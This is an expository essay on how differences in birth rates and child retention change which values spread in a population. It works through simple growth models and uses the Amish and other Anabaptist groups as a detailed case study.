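# Differential Reproduction and the Persistence of Values

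## How reproduction can select values

Differential reproduction means that some groups in a population leave more descendants than others. When children grow up to share their parents' values, this difference also changes which values are common, even if no one changes their mind.

Two imaginary farming communities each have 1,000 adults, half of them women. The only difference is that couples in one raise two children, while couples in the other raise four because they believe big families are good. All the children survive, marry within their community and live as their parents did. After one generation, the two-child community again has 1,000 adults, while the four-child community has 2,000. After three generations, they have 1,000 and 8,000. Counting only the newest generation of adults, people who favour big families have grown from half of the combined population to eight-ninths, without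 anyone in the two-child community changing their mind.

Other habits of the four-child community would have become more common along with it. If its members had also rested every Saturday, people who do so would now make up eight-ninths of the total too, even though the habit doesn't raise anyone's birth rate.

### Terms

Here, a value is a conviction about what is good, right or worth doing that guides how a person acts. Researchers on cultural change treat values as a kind of cultural trait. *Inferring individual-level processes from population-level patterns in cultural evolution* (Kandler, Wilder and Fortunato, 2017) defines a cultural trait as any information that people can pass on socially, for example by teaching or imitation.

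Children can take up a value from their parents (parental transmission) or from peers, teachers, media or other adults (non-parental transmission). Researchers call learning from parents "vertical", learning from one's own generation "horizontal", and learning from older people who are not one's parents "oblique". *Vertical and horizontal transmission*, a chapter on cultural evolution, traces these terms to epidemiology. A disease can also pass from mother to child or between strangers.

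The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates. Replacement level is the fertility at which a generation replaces itself, about 2.1 children per woman where few children die. Natural increase is births minus deaths in a group, not counting people who join or leave.

That last exclusion is important because people join and leave groups. Switching means moving from one's childhood group or religion to another, or to none. The retention rate is the share of children raised in a group who belong to it as adults. Pew Research Center (2025), a US polling organisation, prefers "switching" to "conversion" because people move in every direction and often without any ritual.

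Researchers can measure religious retention by asking people which religion they grew up in and which they have now. *Why Do Some Americans Leave Their Religion While Others Stay?* (Alper, Tevington and colleagues, 2025) uses a survey that asked 36,908 US adults both questions, and counts anyone who gave the same answer to both as having stayed. By this measure, 82% of Americans who grew up Hindu are still Hindu, compared with 70% for Protestants and 57% for Catholics. The figure is 73% for people who grew up with no religion, which suggests that secular parents pass on their outlook too. Among people who switched, 85% say they had done so by age 30.

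A group's retention rate depends on how broadly the group is defined. In the American figures, a Methodist who becomes a Baptist is still a Protestant, but a Catholic who becomes a Protestant has switched. The worldwide comparison by Pew Research Center (2025) does not count that Catholic as a switcher, because it includes only moves into and out of whole religions such as Christianity or Islam.

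### Three conditions for selection

Biologists have a standard account of what natural selection requires. Lewontin (1970), in *The units of selection*, put it as three principles: individuals differ, the differences affect survival and reproduction, and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. Applied to values and family size, the principles become these conditions:

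1. People differ in the value.
2. The value affects how many children they raise.
3. Their children tend to share it.

These conditions don't require genes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* explains that natural selection only needs offspring to resemble their parents, for whatever reason, so it is enough if parents teach their children at home. But all three conditions have to hold. Mesoudi (2011), whose own three conditions are variation, competition and inheritance, stresses in *Cultural Evolution* that evolution does not happen if any one is missing.

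First, selection requires variation. Both farming communities presumably think it wrong to let a child starve. After three generations, the four-child community has multiplied the number of people who hold this view, but its share is still 100% because everyone held it at the start.

American Catholics illustrate what happens when a value stops affecting family size. In the decade after the Second World War, they had only slightly more children than other Americans. The gap widened markedly during the baby boom, then nearly closed by the mid-1970s. Once the gap closes, Catholicism cannot grow as a share of the population through births, even if Catholic parents reliably pass it on to their children.

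FORRT's *The end of "Catholic" fertility*, an entry in a catalogue of replication studies, records a 1984 replication by Mosher and Hendershot. Like the original study, the replication found Catholic and non-Catholic fertility converging, but with a larger gap remaining. Among Catholic wives, the fertility gap between those who took communion more often and those who took it less often was not closing. Being Catholic may therefore have been losing its connection with family size while devoutness remained connected to it, so selection can weaken on one value and continue on another within the same church.

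Gaps of this kind still exist. In *Religion, fertility and child-rearing*, Smith, Cooperman and colleagues (2025) found that among Americans aged 40 to 59, most of whom have finished having children, Christians had an average of 2.2 children and people with no religion had 1.8. The comparison calls for a little caution because it groups people by their current religion. Some parents may return to church once they have children to raise, and any part of the gap that comes from this is not evidence that faith leads to larger families.

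A value can spread through large families without causing them. In the farming example, the weekly day of rest became more common because the people who kept it also happened to hold a norm of having many children. It would stop spreading as soon as people who kept the rest day began having only two children.

The condition that modern societies weaken most is that children share their parents' value. Suppose that every child in both farming communities tossed a coin to decide whether to favour big or small families. The next generation would have 3,000 adults, two-thirds of them from four-child homes, and half would favour big families, as before. The extra births would have increased the population without changing how common each value was.

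No real group loses as many of its children as that, but some lose a lot. Members of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints (the Mormons) are still among the Americans most likely to have children under 18 at home, behind only Hindus and Muslims. Yet The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) reports that only 54% of those who grew up in the church still identify with it, down from 70% in Pew's 2008 report. Large families do much less to pass on a faith when nearly half of the children leave it.

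How parents raise their children seems to affect whether the children keep their religion. Alper and colleagues scored childhood homes by churchgoing, family talk about religion and similar habits. Of people from the most religious homes, 82% had kept their childhood religion, compared with 47% of those from the least religious. The scores rely on adults' memories of childhood, which may have shifted with their beliefs, but the gap is wide.

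### Persuasion and the success of groups

Values also spread because people change their minds, and this can easily outweigh a difference in births. In the example of the farming communities, if half of the children from the four-child community come to prefer their neighbours' way of life and move, the four-child community stays at 1,000 adults. The two-child community doubles to 2,000 because of the newcomers.

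In *Evolution*, Richerson and Boyd (2000) propose attributing each change in a culture to one of several causes. Some changes are accidents, such as misremembering. Others come from decisions, as when people invent things, weigh the available alternatives, or copy the majority or whoever looks successful. Natural selection is a separate cause, which acts through deaths as well as births. In their example, drunk drivers who die can no longer be imitated. This section is concerned with births.

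Richerson and Boyd apply the scheme to American Protestants, using figures that Roof and McKinney published in 1987. They conclude that conservative churches were growing because their members had more children and kept most of them in the faith. Conservative women averaged 2.54 births and liberal women 1.97. Observers tended to credit the growth to energetic recruiting, but conservative Protestants had a net gain from switching of 2.8%, less than the liberal Protestants' 3.7%. Richerson and Boyd caution that a fuller analysis of the surveys, by T. W. Smith in 1991, found the overall growth of fundamentalism to be more modest than these figures imply.

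A value can also spread because it makes a group richer or better at war. In *The Descent of Man*, Darwin described how someone in a tribe invents a new snare or weapon, the others copy it, and the tribe grows, spreads and supplants its neighbours. The winners bring their customs with them, including those that didn't help them win.

Group success differs from reproduction because the members of a defeated group may survive. Richerson and Boyd note that in small-scale warfare, a beaten group usually breaks up and its members take refuge with friends and relatives in other groups. The refugees may have as many children as anyone, but their old way of life disappears because they and their children adopt their hosts' ways. Using records of such warfare in Highland New Guinea, Soltis and colleagues estimated that a new, advantageous custom would take roughly a thousand years to become common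 across a population of groups through this process. A twofold difference in family size, with no one leaving, produces a comparable change in three or four generations.

In practice, the processes occur together. Darwin's tribe wins by its weapon, but it also "increases in number" through reproduction, and its members have the weapon because they copied the inventor. One can still separate each process's contribution by counting the children born and kept, the adults who switched groups, and the groups that dissolved.

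None of these counts measures whether a value is right, and this is clearest for reproduction. If the two-child community kept the weekly day of rest instead of the four-child one, and nothing else changed, the practice would shrink to one-ninth of the population after three generations instead of growing to eight-ninths. The difference comes from family size, not from whether people ought to rest one day a week. When Richerson and Boyd call conservative religious doctrines "fitter" than liberal ones, they mean, as a biologist would, that the doctrines were leaving more adherents at the time. They write that natural selection has no long-run goal and may favour a trait in one generation and its opposite in the next. By the same reasoning, a shrinking share does not show that a value is mistaken. Persuasion is slightly more likely to track the truth, since some people change their minds for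 good reasons, but copying the majority or the successful is a poor substitute for a reason.

### Where the idea came from

The comparison between cultural change and natural selection is nearly as old as Darwin's theory. The philosopher William James drew it in 1880, believing he was the first to notice it. The modern line of work began in 1965, when the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that selection acts directly on what people learn from one another, as well as on their genes. In 1973, Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman began to model the idea mathematically, using methods from population genetics.

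Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's 1981 book examined why the average number of children per woman in Italy fell from about five to two, starting in the nineteenth century. Selection could hardly have caused this, since women with five children were leaving more descendants than women with two. If daughters had learned family size only from their mothers, large families would have remained common. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman concluded that women were learning from their peers and from other women of their mothers' generation. *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (Boyd and Richerson, 1985) has a chapter on the natural selection of cultural variations, and it also covers the demographic transition, the shift from large to small families as societies modernise.

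The theory explains why the values of large families should spread, but its founders developed it with a major historical case in mind in which those values declined. Colleran (2016) notes in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* that the founding texts treated falling birth rates as the standard example of culture leading people away from maximising their descendants. She also reviews a model by Kolk and colleagues in which children copy their parents' preferences faithfully and the preference for many children inevitably takes over.

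The argument for expecting reproduction to select values in the real world is called the demographic imperative. All else being equal, a group whose members have more children will make up a growing share of the population, and its values will spread with it. That claim is close to arithmetic. The disagreements are about whether all else is equal, including how many children leave the group, how many outsiders join, who migrates, who dies young, and how early women have their children.

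The share of a group with children at home also depends on the group's age. Smith and colleagues found that American Christians, although they have larger families, are slightly less likely than people with no religion to have children under 18 at home (27% against 29%). Christians are older on average, and many of their children have already grown up.

Richerson and Boyd wrote that liberal democracy will eventually disappear if some fundamentalist movement keeps its birth rate high while supporters of liberal traditions have ever fewer children. But they thought it may last indefinitely if liberal values keep attracting people who grew up in larger and more traditional families.

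## How birth rates and retention set a group's growth

The four-child farming community started as half of the population, but a group with large families is more often a small minority. Whether it would take a century or a millennium to become a majority depends on how many children its members have, how early they have them, and how many of those children stay in the group.

### The odds rule

The ratio of two groups' sizes behaves more simply than either group's share. Suppose that group A grows at a steady rate of a per year and group B at b. After t years, A has multiplied by e^(at) and B by e^(bt), where e is about 2.718, the base of natural logarithms. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds rule:

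ratio of A to B after t years = ratio at the start × e^(st), where s = a − b

The ratio gives A's odds, so one member of A for every 99 of B is odds of 1 to 99, or a share of 1%. The difference s is the selection strength. Only s affects how the odds change, so a baby boom that raises both growth rates by the same amount makes no difference. Counting errors can also cancel out. Qin (2026), in *On the Connection Between Differential Population Growth Rate and Epidemic Reproduction Numbers*, points out that if surveillance misses the same fraction of two virus variants, their ratio is still right, and the same is true for a census of two religions.

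To grow from 1% to 50% of the population, a group must raise its odds from 1/99 to 1, a factor of 99. The natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.6, so this takes about 4.6/s years.

| Selection strength (s), per year | Years from 1% to 10% | Years from 10% to 50% | Years from 1% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,398 | 2,197 | 4,595 |
| 0.5% | 480 | 439 | 919 |
| 1% | 240 | 220 | 460 |
| 2% | 120 | 110 | 230 |
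| 3% | 80 | 73 | 153 |
| 4% | 60 | 55 | 115 |
| 5% | 48 | 44 | 92 |

The group's share follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve, which climbs slowly at first, fastest around 50%, and slowly again near 100%. In the farming example, the ratio doubles every generation. With 25-year generations, s is about 2.8% a year, and a four-child community that began at 1% would reach 50% after about 166 years. It would spend more than half of that time getting from 1% to 10%.

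Biologists use the same rule for anything that multiplies. *Population genetics* (2024), an introduction for physicists, defines the selection coefficient of a bacterial strain as its fitness relative to a rival, minus one. When the advantage is small, the coefficient nearly equals the change per generation in the logarithm of the ratio of the two strains' sizes. The two measures differ more when the advantage is large. The farming community's coefficient would be 1, while the logarithm of its ratio rises by only 0.69 per generation.

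*Observation delays can bias inference of selective advantage in evolutionary competition* (Valaška and Boďová, 2026) fitted the rule to coronavirus variants in the United Kingdom. Delta gained on Alpha at 0.107 per day, and Omicron BA.1 gained on Delta at 0.237 per day. At those rates, Delta would go from 1% to half of cases in about 43 days, and Omicron BA.1 in about 19. The changes in the human table take centuries only because human generations are long and most differences in growth are small.

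The rule assumes steady growth rates, which human groups seldom have. When the rates change, a value of s estimated from past data may be a poor guide to the next period. Valaška and Boďová found that the estimate can also be badly off if the counts of the two types lag behind events by different amounts, even when the data fit a logistic curve well. Something similar could happen if one church counts infants as members and another counts people only when they join as adults. The lag doesn't affect the estimate of s when growth is steady, but if birth rates are falling, the comparison is between one church's recent births and the other's births from twenty years ago.

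### The retained growth factor

Births and retention together determine a group's growth from one generation to the next. Let F be the number of daughters per woman, including only those who survive to have children of their own. Counting only women avoids tracking couples and makes replacement level exactly 1. Where few children die, F is approximately the total fertility rate divided by 2.1, so a group with 6.3 children per woman has an F of about 3.

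If every daughter stays, the group multiplies by F each generation. If only a fraction p of them stay, and nobody joins from outside, it multiplies by p × F, the retained growth factor. The group grows if this factor is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) derive this condition in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, as the simplest case of a model with two types of women, one with large families and one with small. They were responding to the argument, discussed in a later section, that inherited family size must eventually make the world's population grow again. The condition applies to any group that depends on its own children for new members.

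A group without converts stays the same size when its retention rate is 1/F, where F is the average number of daughters per woman. It has to keep 83% of its daughters if women average 1.2 each, half if they average 2, and a third if they average 3. At the 54% retention found among Americans raised as Latter-day Saints, a church without converts would need about 1.85 daughters per woman, or 3.9 children, to maintain its numbers.

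If half of a group's children leave it, its growth factor falls as much as if its births had halved. Retention cannot exceed 100%, while fertility can rise until it reaches biological limits. A group that already keeps 90% of its children can therefore raise its growth factor by at most a ninth through better retention.

In the model, p is the chance that a daughter adopts her mother's *family size*. This chance equals the group's retention rate only if belonging to the group goes with having a large family, a link that weakened among American Catholics after the baby boom.

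### Switching in both directions

Because real groups gain people as well as lose them, the full model of Arenberg and colleagues lets daughters switch in either direction between having large and small families. Large-family women have F daughters each, which is above replacement, and a fraction p of those daughters also have large families. Small-family women have G daughters each, which is below replacement, and a fraction q of those daughters also have small families.

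In the paper's example, F is 1.2, G is 0.33, p is 80% and q is 75%. Large families are the more attractive way of life here, because a quarter of small-family daughters adopt it and only a fifth of large-family daughters give it up. The table, which demographers call a transition matrix, shows how many daughters of each type one woman contributes to the next generation.

| | Per large-family woman | Per small-family woman |
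|---|---|---|
| Large-family daughters | pF = 0.96 | (1 − q)G = 0.0825 |
| Small-family daughters | (1 − p)F = 0.24 | qG = 0.2475 |

To get the next generation, multiply the first column by the number of large-family women and the second by the number of small-family women, then add across each row. Starting with 1,000 women, of whom 100 have large families, the population develops like this:

| Generation | Large-family women | Small-family women | Total | Large-family share |
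|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 1 | 170 | 247 | 417 | 41% |
| 2 | 184 | 102 | 286 | 64% |
| 3 | 185 | 69 | 254 | 73% |
| 4 | 183 | 62 | 245 | 75% |
| 10 | 169 | 55 | 224 | 75% |

The large-family share rises from a tenth to three-quarters and then stops. By that point both types are shrinking at the same pace. Any starting mix ends up in the same place, where each generation is a fixed multiple of the one before. That multiple is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix, and for two types it has a formula:

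λ = ½ × [pF + qG + √((pF + qG)² − 4(p + q − 1)FG)]

With the numbers above, λ is about 0.987. In the settled mix, the number of large-family women must also multiply by 0.987, so 0.96 times their number plus 0.0825 times the number of small-family women must equal 0.987 times the number of large-family women. This holds when there are about 0.325 small-family women for each large-family woman, which makes the large-family share about 75%. As a check, if three-quarters of women have 1.2 daughters and one quarter have 0.33, the average is 0.98, and the unrounded shares give 0.987.

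A survey of this population would find a clear link between mothers' and daughters' family sizes. The daughter of a woman with a large family has an 80% chance of having a large family herself, compared with 25% for the daughter of a woman with a small family. Large families would also be the norm, yet the population is shrinking toward zero.

It gets there very slowly, however. A factor of 0.987 halves the population in about 52 generations, or nearly 1,500 years. The example also sits close to the dividing line. In their appendix, Arenberg and colleagues derive the retention rate at which decline turns into growth:

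critical p = [1 − FG + qG(F − 1)] / [F(1 − G)]

In this example, the population grows if it keeps more than 81.3% of large-family daughters, so keeping 82% instead of 80% would be enough. The example proves that decline is possible under these conditions, but it gives little evidence of how likely decline is.

The formula also shows that converts make little difference when the people being converted have few children. Without any converts, the critical retention rate would be 83.3%. Converting a quarter of all small-family daughters lowers it by only two percentage points. Converts matter in the first generation, when small-family women are still numerous, and make up 74 of that generation's 170 large-family women. After that, too few small-family daughters remain for conversion to add many women to the group.

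### Share and size

A group that wins no converts and starts small gains share of the population if its retained growth factor, pF, is above G, the number of daughters per woman among everyone else, but it gains members only if pF is above 1. When everyone else is below replacement, a group whose pF falls between G and 1 will make up a growing share of the population while its own numbers fall.

Under the odds rule, a group's share of the population can grow even while its membership falls. Suppose a sect has 10,000 members in a country of a million people, and nobody switches. The sect shrinks by 0.5% a year and everyone else by 1.5%. After 460 years, about 1,000 people remain in each group, so the sect's share has risen from 1% to half.

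Children who leave also limit a group's share of the population. If the group gains no converts and pF is above G, its share eventually settles at (pF − G)/(F − G). For example, a group that has 3 daughters per woman (F) and keeps 85% of them (p), among people who have 0.8 (G), would end up at about 80% of the population. The rest would be largely its own former members and their descendants. Under the simple odds rule, which assumes that no one leaves, the group's share would go to 100%.

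### Do switching rates stay fixed?

The settled share of 75% is an example of a more general result that demographers debated in 1993. In *Differential Fertility and the Distribution of Traits*, Preston and Campbell (1993) examined an old fear that average IQ must fall because people with lower scores have more children. Using a two-sex model, they showed that constant differences in fertility will, under a wide variety of conditions, lead to a stable distribution of scores. With the same fertility gap, the average can rise, fall or stay constant on the way there, depending on where the population starts relative to that distribution.

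*Differential Reproduction* (2009), a set of lecture notes, uses a simplified model with one parent per child and seven IQ classes. In this model, the most fertile class takes over completely only if every child stays in the parent's class. The fertility gap is deliberately exaggerated, with parents in the lowest class having 3.5 children each and those in the highest class 0.5. Because some children move to other classes, the lowest class still settles at only 17% of the population, and the highest at 6%. If the gap is reversed, the lowest class settles at 2% and the highest at 23%.

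The mathematics behind this is the Perron–Frobenius theorem. If descendants of any class can reach every other class, and all the classes can be occupied together after some number of generations, then repeatedly multiplying by the same matrix leads to one fixed mix with every class represented. The weak point is the assumption that the matrix stays the same. *Comment on Preston and Campbell's "Differential Fertility and the Distribution of Traits"* (Lam, 1993) gave examples of when the model does and does not apply. As Arenberg and colleagues summarise the objection, fixed transition rates drive the convergence. If so, the steady mix results from that assumption and tells us little about populations in which the rates change.

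There are good reasons to expect retention to change as a group grows. Under standard genetic inheritance, the chance that a child shows a parent's trait depends on how common the trait is, because the other parent is more likely to carry a common trait. Values plausibly work similarly. A larger religious group can offer its young people more marriage partners, schools and jobs, which make it easier to stay. But growth could also weaken retention if a bigger group mixes more with its neighbours or polices its members less.

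Suppose that, in the same example, the retention rate of large-family women rises with their share of the population, from 80% when they are rare to 100% when they are everyone. If the other numbers stay the same, the mix no longer settles at 75%. Large-family women eventually make up the whole population, which then grows by a fifth every generation instead of shrinking.

Lam's objection therefore seriously weakens any claim that a population with a fertility gap must settle into a stable mix of groups. It matters much less for Arenberg and colleagues, who use fixed rates for convenience and claim only that inherited family size does not guarantee growth. One counterexample is enough to show that. They also found decline in versions of their model where the transition rates change over time or with the composition of the population.

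### From generations to years

The retained growth factor counts generations and the odds rule counts years. To convert one into the other, take the natural logarithm of pF and divide by the length of a generation, T, which is roughly the average age at which women have their daughters:

yearly growth rate ≈ ln(pF) / T

Qin gives the same conversion for infections and notes that it assumes a fixed interval between generations. If the intervals vary widely, the formula changes. For human births, a fixed interval is a reasonable approximation because women's childbearing years are limited.

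| Retained growth factor (pF) | Yearly growth if T = 25 | Yearly growth if T = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.89% | −0.74% |
| 1.2 | 0.73% | 0.61% |
| 1.5 | 1.62% | 1.35% |
| 2 | 2.77% | 2.31% |
| 2.5 | 3.67% | 3.05% |

In the earlier example, the group has 3 daughters per woman and 85% retention, and everyone else has 0.8 daughters per woman. If a generation lasts 28 years for both, the group grows by 3.3% a year and everyone else shrinks by 0.8%, so s is about 4.1%. By the odds rule, the group needs 111 years to go from 1% to half of the population. Adding the people who leave the group to the rest of the population raises this to about 119 years. The odds rule works well while a group is small, because the people who leave it add little to the majority they join.

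Earlier childbearing makes a growing group grow faster even if nobody has more children. Coale and Tye (1961), in *The Significance of Age-Patterns of Fertility in High Fertility Populations*, found an example in Singapore. After allowing for deaths, Chinese women there were having 2.88 daughters and Malaysian women 2.64, yet the Malaysian population had the higher natural increase, 3.8% a year against 3.5%. Malaysian generations were shorter, at 26.4 years against 29.1. To rule out differences in mortality and existing age structure, Coale and Tye applied the same death rates to both birth patterns and calculated the long-run growth. The population with the Malaysian pattern still grew faster, at 4.0% against 3.6%.

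Coale and Tye give two reasons why a group grows faster when women have children younger. The women are less likely to die before having them, and each generation's growth happens over fewer years. The second reason accounts for most of the effect where few people die young. Coale and Tye compared the Hutterites, a communal Christian group in North America, with the Cocos Islanders, who married earlier. If women in both groups had 4 daughters each and life expectancy was 70, the islanders' timing of births would produce growth of 4.8% a year and the Hutterites' 4.2%. The Hutterites would have needed 4.78 daughters per woman to match the islanders' growth.

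The timing of births matters much less in a slow-growing population. Coale and Tye cite an early calculation for white Americans in 1920, in which having every child five years later slowed growth as much as cutting births by about 5%.

Below replacement, the effect can reverse, because when each generation is smaller than the last, longer generations spread the decline over more years. Coale and Tye mentioned this in passing, and Caswell (2026), in *Delayed reproduction has unexpected effects on population growth and structure*, works it out in full, with Japan and Slovakia as examples. In the long run, a population whose women have 0.8 daughters each shrinks by 0.9% a year if they have them at 25, but by 0.7% if they have them at 31. The switch to later births also causes a temporary shortage of babies, and Coale and Tye stress that these missing births are not made up later.

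Late childbearing among people with small families thus slightly weakens selection against their values, provided they end up with as many children as before. Early childbearing in a fast-growing group has a larger effect, strengthening selection for that group's values. If women in the 3-daughter group have their children at 25 on average and everyone else at 31, instead of 28 for both, s rises from 4.1% to about 4.5% a year. Under the odds rule, the group then reaches half the population after 103 years instead of 111.

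## The Amish and other Anabaptists

The imaginary group with 3 daughters per woman and 85% retention closely resembles the Amish, a Christian group whose ancestors moved from Europe to North America in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The Amish are Anabaptists, meaning they baptise only people old enough to choose it. They travel by horse and buggy, and most speak a German dialect called Pennsylvania Dutch.

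The Young Center's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026), from Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania, puts the number of Amish in North America at 421,200, including children, which is 32% more than in 2017. The center attributes the growth to two causes: families have five or more children on average, and 85% or more of those children join the church.

The center also claims that the population doubles about every 20 years, but its own figures show somewhat slower growth. The population has grown by an average of 3.1% a year since 2017, a rate that would double it in about 22 years. In the latest year the Amish added about 10,245 people, or 2.5%, a rate that would double the population in about 28 years.

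But one slow year is weak evidence of a slowdown. Donnermeyer (2015), in *Doubling Time and Population Increase of the Amish*, used household counts that local correspondents had sent to an Amish monthly. Doubling times calculated from single pairs of years ranged from 18 to 25 years, and the average for 2009–2014 was 20.5. Donnermeyer criticised the Young Center for estimating growth from the number of congregations, because a congregation that splits adds one to the count without adding people. The number of congregations has indeed grown faster than the population since 2017, at a rate that would double the number of congregations in 19 years.

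### How many children Amish women have

National surveys rarely identify the Amish. Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff (2025), in *Amish fertility in the United States*, found them indirectly in the American Community Survey, a government survey that recruits about 3 million people a year. They used three definitions:

- people who speak Pennsylvania Dutch at home
- people who speak Pennsylvania Dutch, German, Dutch or Swiss and have no phone at home
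- Pennsylvania Dutch speakers who live on farms without phones

Almost everyone in the farm sample is probably Amish, but it is small. The language sample is larger and may include some former Amish.

Stone and colleagues then compared the survey with 71 directories that Amish communities compile for their own use, covering 54,731 households. The directories list real Amish families but miss roughly a tenth of the population, including many of the strictest groups. Both the directories and the language sample give just over six children per woman, which is reassuring because the two sources have different weaknesses.

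To look for birth control, Stone and colleagues examined how married women's birth rates decline with age. The decline follows a known biological pattern when couples do nothing to limit births, and is steeper when they stop after having enough children. A standard index, the Coale–Trussell *m*, measures how much steeper. Values near 0 suggest no control, and values between 1 and 4 suggest deliberate control. American women in general show strong control. The directories and the language sample show a little, and the farm sample shows essentially none. At the birth rates in the farm sample, a woman married throughout her childbearing years would have about 11 children, compared with about 7 in the directories.

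Amish fertility also moves with events outside the community. In an earlier essay, *How Long Until We're All Amish?* (2018), Lyman Stone found that births in the Amish settlement around Geauga County, Ohio, had risen and fallen with American fertility, though at a much higher level. Stone suspected that the economy was the cause, because Amish businesses sell to outsiders.

### From births to growth

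The demographer Cory Anderson told Penn State that Amish women average 6.1 children and that about 85% of people born Amish stay Amish. Dividing 6.1 by 2.1 gives about 2.9 daughters per woman, and multiplying by 0.85 gives a growth factor of about 2.5 per generation after accounting for those who leave.

Converting this to yearly growth requires the length of a generation. Amish women marry at around 21, but many have children into their forties, and the birth rates in the directories imply that mothers are about 30 on average across all births. The population should therefore grow by 3.0% a year and double in 23 years. The observed figures since 2017 are 3.1% and 22 years, and a retention rate of 87% or 88% would make the estimate match. If women had five children each, doubling would take nearly 30 years, so the Young Center's "five or more" must in practice be closer to six.

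Converts contribute almost nothing to Amish growth. Amish America's *Study: Only 154 People Have Joined the Amish in Nearly a Century* summarises research by Anderson and Thiehoff, who searched Amish directories for non-Amish surnames and asked two well-informed converts to fill the gaps. The 154 converts they found amount to about 0.15% of the baptised members alive in 2010, and many later left. Twenty-four had joined a small network of churches in Maine that hold services in English, which suggests language keeps many outsiders away.

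### What keeps children Amish

Young Amish people decide whether to accept baptism between 16 and their early twenties, after a period of greater freedom called Rumspringa. Leaving has much more serious social consequences after baptism because of shunning. *Key Decisions in the Lives of the Old Order Amish* (Greksa and Korbin, 2002) explains that someone who never joins the church loses some contact with family and neighbours, whereas someone who leaves after baptism faces excommunication and often loses contact completely. Communities vary a good deal in how strictly they shun.

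Most of the other barriers make Amish life easier to continue and outside life harder to enter. *Neighbors’ social attitudes predict variations in live births among the Amish* (Shetler and Anderson, 2025) describes communities that restrict phones and computers, worship at one another's homes and rely heavily on face-to-face contact. Marriage and a first child bring a social standing that single and childless adults have no equivalent way to earn. In Holmes County, Ohio, Shetler and Anderson found that some households near church leaders had more children. However, the pattern differed by age and strictness, and families may have chosen their neighbours.

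Congregations also stay small, at roughly 20 to 40 households, and split as they grow. Each follows its own set of rules, the *Ordnung*. People unhappy with the rules can move to another settlement without giving up the faith, and Greksa and Korbin think that some of the 14–20% of adult children who moved away from Geauga did so for this reason. The Amish founded 43 new settlements in the year to June 2026.

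The effect of schooling is harder to assess. Amish children finish school after eighth grade, at about 14, because their parents believe high school would draw them away from farm and family. Many states tried to make them stay longer, but in 1972 the Supreme Court ruled for the Amish in *Wisconsin v. Yoder*. Wang (2009), in *Making Sect Life Better*, predicted that the ruling would lead more of them to leave the church, even though less schooling might be expected to keep them in it. Members depend on one another for help with barn-raisings, illness and debts, so the church gains from excluding people who would put their careers first, and a ban on high school drives away those with the most to gain from education.

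Wang compared Pennsylvania Dutch speakers born in 1958 or later, who benefited from the ruling, with those born earlier, using other Americans as a control group. The exemption cut schooling by about 10 to 13 months and, by Wang's estimate, caused 7–9% to leave.

The Geauga records do not fit Wang's estimate well. Greksa and Korbin found that only about 5% of the people born there between 1958 and 1967 had left for any reason, a smaller share than Wang attributes to the ruling alone. The ruling may have changed less in Ohio because the state had reached a partial compromise with the Amish in 1958. Even so, Wang's estimate cannot hold everywhere, and it is unclear whether the schooling rule raises or lowers retention overall.

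### Who leaves

Stricter groups keep more of their children. Quaker Theology's *The Retention of Young People by the Quakers and the Amish* gives retention rates for three Ohio groups in 2005, and *The Varying Fertilities of the Amish Groups of Holmes County, Ohio* gives the average number of births for women aged 45 and over in the same groups. Together they imply very different growth, assuming 30-year generations:

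| Group, from least to most strict | Children per woman | Retention | Retained growth factor | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Order | 5.8 | 60% | 1.6 | 1.7% |
| Old Order | 6.1 | 86% | 2.5 | 3.0% |
| Andy Weaver | 7.8 | 97% | 3.6 | 4.3% |

The growth rates are rough because the data on births and retention cover different areas, and counting only women who reached 45 in the church may overstate average births. But the gap is large enough that, at a selection strength of 2.6% a year, the ratio of Andy Weaver to New Order members would double about every 27 years. The Swartzentruber Amish, who are even stricter, average 10.4 births per woman.

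This should make the Amish stricter over time, unless strict congregations relax their rules or lose members to more lenient ones. The Amish have relaxed some rules. Factory work was once grounds for excommunication, but by 1993 a third of male household heads in Geauga worked in factories or the lumber trade, and only 17% farmed. A group can therefore keep nearly all its children and still lose some of its original values.

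In Geauga, the move off the farm did not make young people more likely to leave the Amish. Greksa and Korbin found that 15% of farming families there had had at least one child leave, compared with 13% of families whose fathers worked in factories or lumber and 12% of those whose fathers worked in construction. But an older study of Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, found that the children of non-farmers were 5.7 times as likely to leave as the children of farmers. Leaving farming has not always meant smaller families. Amish America's *Lancaster County Amish* reports that families there stayed large as the share of men who farm declined.

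In Geauga, men and women left at similar rates, and first-born children left about as often as later ones. Departure rates varied much more between families. Of the 674 families with adult children, 78% had lost none, while the 22 families that had each lost four or more accounted for 37% of all departures.

### Do departures select for staying?

If parents pass on an inclination to stay in a group, whether through genes or upbringing, departures should make the group more loyal over time. The people least inclined to stay raise their children elsewhere, so each new generation comes from parents who stayed.

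In the Geauga settlement, about 30% of those born between 1928 and 1937 left the Amish, compared with 5% of those born between 1958 and 1967. In the Elkhart-LaGrange settlement in Indiana, the rate fell from about 18% to 5% between 1920 and 1969. Departures also cluster in certain families, which suggests that something about the family affects whether people leave.

But the same clustering limits how quickly selection could have worked. Selection would work fastest if each family had its own leaving rate and children who stayed passed exactly this rate on to the families they started. In that case, if family sizes were equal, the overall leaving rate would fall each generation by a fraction equal to the correlation between siblings. In Geauga, about a third of children left if the sibling born just before them had left, and roughly 5% if that sibling had stayed, which makes the correlation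 about 0.3. One generation of selection would therefore lower a leaving rate of 30% to about 21%. Geauga's rate fell to 5% in about one generation, which would have required a correlation of more than 0.8.

Even 0.3 probably overstates what children inherit. Greksa and Korbin suggest that an older sibling who has left may show a wavering younger one that leaving is possible, which would make departures cluster among siblings without any inherited disposition.

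Other causes could easily account for the rest of the fall. Once the Amish accepted wage work, young people could stay near their families without buying a farm. A farmer needs 40 to 60 acres, while a wage labourer needs only 2 to 4 for the horses. Greksa and Korbin also argue that the boundary between Amish and outside society has become clearer because outside society has changed much faster. Some of the fall may not be real, since the youngest people in the sample were only 25 and a few may have left later.

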